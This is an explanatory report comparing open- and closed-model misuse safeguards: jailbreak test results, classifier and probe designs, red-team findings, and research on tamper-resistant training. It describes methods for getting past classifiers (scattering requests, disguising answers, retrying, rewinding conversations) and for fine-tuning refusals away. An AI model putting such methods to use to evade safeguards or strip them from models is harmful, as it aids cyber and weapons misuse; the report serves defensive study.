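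Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model. This result is less convenient for Anthropic because it makes Z.ai's model look good, though it also makes weak safeguards sound more alarming. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders.

Tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm, provide better support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for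 comment on Irregular's report, and it gave its own account of its safeguards at the launch, before either test.

It is unclear whether Z.ai's safeguards got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because nobody has published results for both models on the same safeguard test. GLM-5.2 withstood public jailbreaks fairly well in CAISI's tests, which used requests that stated a malicious purpose or asked sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.3's safeguards failed most of the time when Anthropic simulated attackers who wanted cyber help, but Anthropic may have used quite different techniques.

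### How much is due to openness

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared Chinese open-weight models, run without added filters, with American closed models, run with whatever filters their developers had set up. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether openness, country or filtering caused the difference.

CAISI's capability tests give some evidence about the effect of the filters, because CAISI used versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off and model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, left in place. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. The closed models may have refused some tasks, but they could not have scored this well if they had refused most of them.

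Trained refusals alone, then, do not stop the leading closed models from writing exploits. If the public versions do refuse this work, much of the protection probably comes from filters. Even if Z.ai trained GLM to refuse as often as the weights of Claude or GPT do, an attacker would still get more help from GLM, because nobody can make the attacker run a filter. CAISI did not publish biology scores with the filters off, so we do not know how much of the gap in biology comes from the model and how much from the service.

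Developers also differ widely. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models and answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese ones. Dombrowski and colleagues tested older open models and found that most of Meta's Llama models refused far more than the smallest Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Closed models vary too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on nearly any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing GLM-5.2 with those two models might give quite different results from comparing it with Claude.

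Some refusals may be missing because the developer wants its model to be good at the requested task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. A company that wants security teams to use its model for this work would not want it to refuse every task that involves an exploit. Closed developers have the same problem, but they can let the model do the work and use account checks to limit who can request it.

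A developer's country could affect how its models respond, through regulation. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web, observes that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Developers tend to put effort into the refusals their regulators check. But the evidence for this explanation is limited, because CAISI's comparison included no closed Chinese model and no American or European open-weight one. The results for Llama, and the presence of gpt-oss among CAISI's reference models in 2025, suggest that an open model can refuse much more than the Chinese ones do, though both are old by now.

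An institute could cheaply run a better experiment by testing CAISI's requests on American open, American closed, Chinese open and Chinese closed models. It would test each closed model with and without filters, and add one standard filter to the open models for comparison. If American open models refused about as often as unfiltered American closed ones, the developer's training would explain most of the response gap. If they refused much less, something about releasing weights would seem to weaken the training, perhaps because developers see little point in refusals that users can remove.

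### Whether the results form a trend

Sorting the results by type of request makes them easier to compare than sorting them by date alone.

| Type of request | Date | Tester | Open model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious, with a known jailbreak | September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Answered 94% |
| Openly malicious (cyber), with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Refused most |
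| Exploit development | July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Refused 0 of 10 |
| Exploit development and simulated attacks | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| Offensive cyber and dual-use biology | August 2026 | SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Refused none |
| Offensive cyber | October 2026 | Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Refused none |

There are signs that open models are getting better at refusing openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2, the best open model of July 2026, resisted them even when testers could choose from 30 jailbreaks. Ten months earlier, a single jailbreak was enough to make DeepSeek's most secure model comply. But the two models come from different companies, and CAISI did not use the same set of requests. Other Chinese models released in 2026 did worse than GLM-5.2, so much of the change may be due to one careful developer.

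Open models' safeguards have not improved for cyber tasks that do not mention a harmful purpose. Four groups of testers found either no refusals or safeguards that did not hinder the work in three open models. The lack of refusals matters more now because the models have become better at these tasks. eWeek reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, more than twice what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 about a month earlier, though the two scores may come from different set-ups.

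The measured response gap therefore probably depends on what the tester asks. An open model might already be within a few points of a closed one on overtly malicious cyber requests but almost 100 points away on exploit development. Anyone who forecasts that the gap will close should say which requests count.

Hardly any data show how the prompt-robustness gap has changed over time, because most of these assessments report only how often a fixed set of attacks worked. CAISI's hijacking test is the exception. It put GLM-5.2 between the other open models and the American closed ones, which is compatible with a narrowing gap, but one measurement is not enough to establish a trend.

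### Why prompt tests give only a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompting. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. A prompt test can show that an open model is easy to misuse, but a model that resists prompting may still be easy to misuse, since tampering may be easier than prompting.

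The tests also understate what prompting can do. CAISI used jailbreaks that were already public, and a skilled attacker could write new ones or adapt an old one to the model. Repeating a request also helps. If a model refuses a certain request nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, but AISI's testers did get past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request.

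Retrying a refused request is riskier on a closed service than on an open model, because failed attempts may lead to a ban. So two models that refuse equally often in a single-attempt test can differ widely in how much protection those refusals provide.

Closed models' scores are also a lower bound on how easily they can be misused, because a better jailbreak may exist than any the testers tried. But attackers usually have no easy way to tamper with a closed model, so the scores are likely to understate the ease of misuse more for open models than for closed ones.

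These results measure how often an attacker can get an answer, not how useful the answer is. CAISI's biology test would count a detailed but wrong answer as compliance, so a high compliance rate can overstate the danger. Exploit tasks avoid this problem because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Open models attempt these tasks without refusing and increasingly succeed at them, which is the most solid evidence that open and closed models respond differently in a way that matters in practice.

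## The protections that closed developers run around their models

CAISI's results suggest that filters provide much of the protection on closed services. If so, open models would have to match the protection those filters give. Developers changed their filters several times in 2026. The most important filters are classifiers, AI systems trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers.

### How a classifier learns a written policy

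Anthropic trains its classifiers using a constitution, a plain-language document that lists which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company uses this document to generate many artificial conversations of both kinds. Anthropic then adds altered versions of these conversations and a large pool of harmless material, and trains the classifier to distinguish harmful content from acceptable content. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

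Defining acceptable uses matters as much as defining harmful ones. A category such as "cyber abuse" covers both attacks and defence against them, so a classifier that only recognised the topic would block both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose constitution lists the legitimate uses to preserve within each topic, including defensive analysis, journalism and support for victims. HaloGuard has open weights, so anyone who wants to protect an open model can use the technique.

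### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The second read each answer as the model wrote it and could stop the model partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past this system. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text. Others had the model disguise its answer to look harmless to anyone who had not seen the question.

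These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions in normal use, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer alongside the prompt. It caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they first put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one reads everything and passes on anything suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they lead to a check by the larger classifier instead of a refusal.

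They then replaced the small classifier with a probe. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. A probe multiplies these numbers by weights of its own and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

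A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm over one odd word, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also made the training depend mostly on the parts of a conversation that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, and the probe would otherwise learn to flag those openings too.

In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

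### Missed attacks, false alarms and computing cost

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recorded a serious weakness when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
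|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the fall in the extra computing these protections need. The 2025 system added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the older system in the table added about as much, the newest adds less than 1%, so the extra computing is no longer much of a reason for a host to run a model without this protection.

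The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious weaknesses are small. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards over time. In 1,736 hours of work on the newest system, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

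Every classifier has a threshold, and making it stricter catches more attacks but wrongly blocks more users. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.05%.) In ten million requests, it stops 99 dangerous ones and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. A developer can accept this for weapons questions, which few people ask for good reasons. It is harder to accept in cybersecurity, where the harmless requests most likely to be blocked come from the people who fix security flaws.

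### One model sold as two products

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Fable was available to everyone and came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos and released it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

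When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user about the switch. A false alarm therefore lowers the quality of the answer rather than blocking it, which let Anthropic set the thresholds much more cautiously. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is far above the 0.05% of requests in the earlier study, although a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover many more topics.

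Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how much capability the switch withholds. On ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark that CAISI also used, Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 40%. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model had usually done some of the work before the switch. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 does. But Opus 4.8 still gives considerable help. For comparison, GLM-5.2 earned 21% when CAISI tested it.

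Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted users more access than other users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it has verified, for instance through its Cyber Verification Program. It has announced a similar scheme for biologists, who would get Fable with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Both schemes, like OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams, depend on checks that the host makes outside the model.

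### How well Fable's safeguards held before launch

At the launch, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But the *System Card* reports that participants spent those hours, over about 100,000 attempts, attacking Opus 4.8 with a similar set of safeguards. A separate private contest on Fable itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. The attackers in the first contest found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as real attackers might.

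Anthropic tested its models with an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation and break a task into small pieces. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its usual safeguards. It got Fable to complete 5%. This is a large improvement within one company on one test, but the attacker was a version of Opus 4.7, and a stronger one might do better.

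Human testers did better than the automated attacker. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox after spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version. UK AISI found a jailbreak for Fable in a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model, working as an agent, to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one.

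Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable and got no harmful answers. A model can therefore resist every known attack in a test and still be broken by experts on the same day. Anthropic itself expected the classifiers to delay the best testers by several days, even under continuous attack.

### The suspension of June 2026

Fable was available for three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals everywhere from using them. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. On 26 June it got permission to restore Mythos for some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

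Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the government's removal of the model to a report by Amazon researchers. Their prompts had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. Anthropic had an interest in making the incident look minor. But if its tests are right, the government cut off everyone's access to a closed model because it gave help that people could also get from a model they can download.

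Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The fix made the safeguards stricter for all users within three weeks. Each publicised failure gives a closed developer a reason to tighten its safeguards again.

Pressure from users pushes developers to loosen these protections. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 screens cyber requests in the same two stages as Fable 5 but hands them to the weaker model less often. Comparisons between an open model and "Claude" should therefore specify which Claude product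 and which month they refer to.

### A severity scale that depends on other models

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the results:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
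- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Assessors may raise the resulting level, for example when no fix is available soon, but may not lower it. If the first score is zero, they stop and record CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates a zero score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that made a model reveal it that month, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

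This rule is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes the standard for closed models depend on what open models can do. If next year's open-weight models can do what a jailbroken Fable does now, the same jailbreak will rank lower on the scale. Under a similar rule, Anthropic wants Fable's classifiers to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find, and generally to allow the rest. Closed developers who follow such rules will relax their safeguards toward those of open models as open models become more capable.

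The policy sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Log analysis and responding to break-ins are classed as benign, so under the policy, Fable's block on Hugging Face's log analysis in July was a false positive.

### How long experts need to break in

UK AISI has measured protection by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

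Two results are too few to show a trend, and these come from the best-defended subject on some of the best-defended systems. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent models, and the testers usually found it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biology. They also found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The safeguards on open-weight models failed quickly, but so did those on closed models whose developers had put little work into them. In 2025, the weakest closed models were therefore already only about as resistant to jailbreak prompts as open ones.

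In a public contest, more capable models were not much harder to break, and differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. Catching up in ability will therefore not be enough for an open model to catch up in safeguards.

UK AISI has published no later measurement that could extend the comparison. It took a few hours to break Fable's safeguards for single questions and days for longer tasks. These times would fit a rising curve, but they do not measure Fable's strength relative to other models because, as the institute warned, they include time spent adapting its methods to long agent tasks. In spring 2026, UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, continuing its record of breaking the systems it tests.

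Anthropic's figures do not rise steadily either. Its testers needed an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak for the older classifiers and 100 hours for the one they found in the exchange classifier. The only serious weakness they found in the newest system took 30 hours to find, though it was not a universal jailbreak. Breaking the best-protected closed services probably now takes an expert days, compared with minutes in 2024, but nobody has shown that the time is still growing.

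The second key update to the International AI Safety Report, from November 2025, found that skilled attackers still got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so a model like this would look well protected in a test that allowed one attempt per request.

### Ways around the classifiers

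An attacker can also avoid the classifiers altogether, for example by using a fine-tuning service. UK AISI notes that the weaknesses these services create may be hard to fix. But the host has some control over this exposure, because it can keep its classifiers running on the customised model or withdraw the service.

Theft of the weights would be much worse. Fable and Mythos differ only in the safeguards around them, so someone who stole Fable's weights would also have those of Mythos. The thief would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model, facing only the model's trained refusals. The more a developer relies on system-level safeguards, the more protection it loses if the weights are stolen, so the security of its servers is part of its defense against misuse.

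Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way, and warns that others could release the resulting models without safeguards. Fable therefore sends suspected distillation requests to the weaker model. If these defences fail often enough, the closed developer's service helps create an open substitute, which makes the developer's other safeguards easier to avoid.

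### What a host can do after an attack succeeds

Classifiers have to decide within moments, but monitoring can take longer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude, after each response, writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent, while flagging 1% of harmless ones. A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for blocking, but here it only adds to the reviewers' work. The catch rates are measured against another classifier's labels, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. Since June, the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

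Investigators need records for this, and Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The records also show which attacks people actually use, so the company can train its classifiers against them.

Patching limits how many harmful answers an attacker can get from a jailbreak, so two models could take equally long to break and still differ greatly in the harm that follows. Suppose an attacker spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak for a closed model, and the host notices and fixes it after 100 harmful answers. That is 18 minutes of skilled work per answer. If the same 30 hours go into an open-weight model, the jailbreak works for as long as copies of the model exist. After 100,000 answers, the work comes to about one second per answer, and anyone else who learns the method can use it without repeating the search.

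Account bans make it harder to search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness in its newest classifiers. A criminal who tried that on the public service would probably lose many accounts, and Anthropic could learn something about the method from each failed attempt.

Companies that host open-weight models can use the same methods, and some of the tools already exist. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites October 2026 work by the research company Goodfire on training and deploying cyber monitors for Kimi K3. When people run K3 on their own machines, any protection has to be in the weights and survive whatever they do to the model.

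## Training a model to resist having its safeguards removed

Since at least 2023, researchers have been trying to train models that are hard to change for harmful purposes. If they succeed, tampering will no longer be the easy way around an open model's safeguards, and the difference in how hard it is to remove safeguards from open and closed models could shrink.

### What a claim of resistance has to specify

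Tamper resistance is the amount of tampering a model-level safeguard withstands before the dangerous capability returns. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares claims about tamper resistance to safe ratings. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and buyers don't take it to mean that the safe is impossible to open. A claim about a model must likewise specify what the attacker has to work with, how much effort they can put in and what counts as success.

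The attacker has all the weights and can change them in many ways, but most proposed defences deal only with further training.

Researchers usually measure the attacker's budget in training steps. In each step, the attacker shows the model a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights to make the model fit them better. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. It excludes attackers who could afford a large share of the computing used in pretraining, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

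An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to answer them usefully. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) therefore counts a model as compromised only if its harmfulness score rises above 10% while its score on general tests stays above 30%. Other researchers use different thresholds, and the choice can determine whether a defence appears to work.

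Qi and colleagues distinguish users who accidentally weaken a safeguard while adapting a model for ordinary work from adversaries who are trying to remove it. A defence that prevents accidental damage may do nothing to stop a deliberate attack.

### Why refusal training comes off so easily

Refusal training changes how a model responds to dangerous requests but leaves most of what it knows in place. An attacker can therefore reverse it with very little training, because they don't have to teach the model any chemistry or virology. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service was enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model.

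Training works by following a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier defences fail because the gradient from harmful examples still points towards weights that produce harmful answers, so an attacker can eventually reach those weights by taking larger steps or using more examples.

They also compared an ordinary Llama-2 model's gradients on 100 batches of harmful examples with its gradients on 100 harmless batches. They found one main direction in which the two sets differed, but could not otherwise distinguish them. This similarity may partly explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

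### TAR and the simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in 2024. Earlier researchers had trained small models against simulated attackers, but TAR was the first method reported to make a modern language model strongly resistant to tampering. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers first gave it an ordinary safeguard by training it to replace its internal representations of hazardous text with random ones. They then trained the model in two nested loops.

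In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps to recover the hazardous knowledge. In the outer loop, the defender measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. The defender then discards the attacked copy and repeats the process 750 times with different attacks. Each outer step also includes training on harmless text, because otherwise the model could resist attack by becoming useless.

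The defender looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

- attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks drawn from a training collection.
- D_TR is a body of text on the hazardous subject.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still does badly on that text.
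- D_retain is a body of harmless text.
- L_retain is the cost of lost ability. It adds the model's prediction errors on harmless text to a penalty for changing its internal representations of that text.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts. Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance three or four times the weight of retained ability.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, it learned to produce an enormous error in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered and succeeded. They had better results by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, which is highest when the model is guessing. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed at all 64 steps.

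Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the finished model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%. RMU is an older method of removing knowledge.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous subject, no defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Hazardous subject, TAR as released | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
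| Hazardous subject, TAR after attacks (average) | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Hazardous subject, RMU after attacks (average) | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Other subjects, TAR as released | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

Models trained with TAR still scored close to chance after attacks that restored nearly everything RMU had suppressed. However, TAR lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a company competing on ability. Averaging across attacks also overstates the protection, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of added weights, and against some that used training settings not included in TAR's own training.

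TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR-trained refusals, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What happened when others tested TAR

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the final version claims resistance to hundreds. Between the two versions, Qi and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise, a similar defence that trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

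Qi and colleagues mostly tested each defence against the kinds of attack its developers said it could resist. They changed small details, such as the order of the training examples, the training software or settings, or the wording of the test prompt. These changes could produce drastically different results, which sometimes contradicted the original claims. The official test of RepNoise involved no randomness, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test five times, the defence could fail. An attacker with a copy of the weights can retry as often as they like, so a defence that depends on the order of the examples offers little protection.

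Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found TAR more resistant to attack but also more damaging to the model. They compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacking each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table shows five of their models. The first three columns give the share of correct answers on a hazardous biology test, using the most successful attack of each kind. The last column gives a score out of 1 for writing long answers.

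| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

TAR was by far the most resistant to tampering, but the model it produced could barely write. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured a 10.6-point loss in ability using multiple-choice questions, and Che and colleagues also found only a moderate loss on a similar test, from 0.64 to 0.54. A model can apparently still choose the right answer after it has lost the ability to write a fluent paragraph, so the 10.6-point loss greatly understates the decline a user would notice.

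### Unlearning, rerouting and self-destruction

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that has already acquired it, so that the model no longer needs to refuse requests for it. One method, RMU, trains the model to respond to hazardous text with meaningless internal representations while keeping its representations of other text unchanged. The model then does little better than guessing on questions about the hazardous subject. But Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which is probably too few to teach a model a subject it has really forgotten. Qi and colleagues also conclude that methods said to unlearn information often leave it in the model in an easily recoverable form.

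Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal computations when it begins to handle something harmful. The developer trains the model so that its representations of harmful inputs are at right angles to the original ones and share as little as possible with them, which leaves the later parts of the model nothing usable to work with. Che and colleagues found it the best overall of the methods they compared, before they took tampering into account. The strongest prompt attack raised the model's score only from 0.26 to 0.28, and the model still wrote well. Tampering raised the score to 0.66, almost as high as with no defence. Rerouting can therefore narrow the gap in robustness to prompt attacks, but it hardly makes the safeguards harder to remove.

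Self-destructing models let the attacker's training proceed but make it damage the model's general ability. In SEAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, the developer calculates one gradient from harmful examples and another from harmless ones, and trains the model to bring their cosine similarity as close as possible to −1, the value at which they point in opposite directions. Then every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at harmless tasks. SEAM also raises the model's error on harmful examples in advance, so that an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage.

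Before any attack, Llama-2-7B scored 50.8% on general tests with SEAM and 51.6% without it, and users could still fine-tune the defended model for harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues then attacked the defended model with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps. Milder attacks failed to make it harmful, and the most aggressive one pushed its general score below 30%, close to the score from random guessing on some of the tests. When they hid harmful examples among harmless ones, its harmfulness score reached at most 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

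These results are better than TAR's, but they come from the method's own developers and from models of at most eight billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks adapted to the defence, but left open whether an attacker could design one that restores a specific harmful skill while protecting the rest of the model. Self-destruction ruins only the copy under attack, so the attacker can start again from the original file with different settings, and the defence has to work every time. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found, in tests that included a small model with a self-destructive safeguard, that defences developers have tested only against retraining can also fail against changes that take less computation.

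A newer idea is to train a model so that, if an attacker removes its refusals, it answers hazardous requests fluently but gets critical details wrong. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained eight models this way. After the attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defence.

This defence is weaker against attackers who ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Russinovich combined 64 answers from one model and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts, and the figure was considerably higher for some other models. The tests also mostly assumed that the attacker had no reliable source to check answers against. A skilled attacker would probably notice many of the errors, so novices are the most likely to act on a wrong answer. The defence may still be worthwhile,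 since there are more novices than experts.

### TamperBench

The developers of each defence used their own tests, so the results are hard to compare. In their review of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues noted that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. In February 2026, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues released *TamperBench*, a common set of tests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which already had a defence built in.

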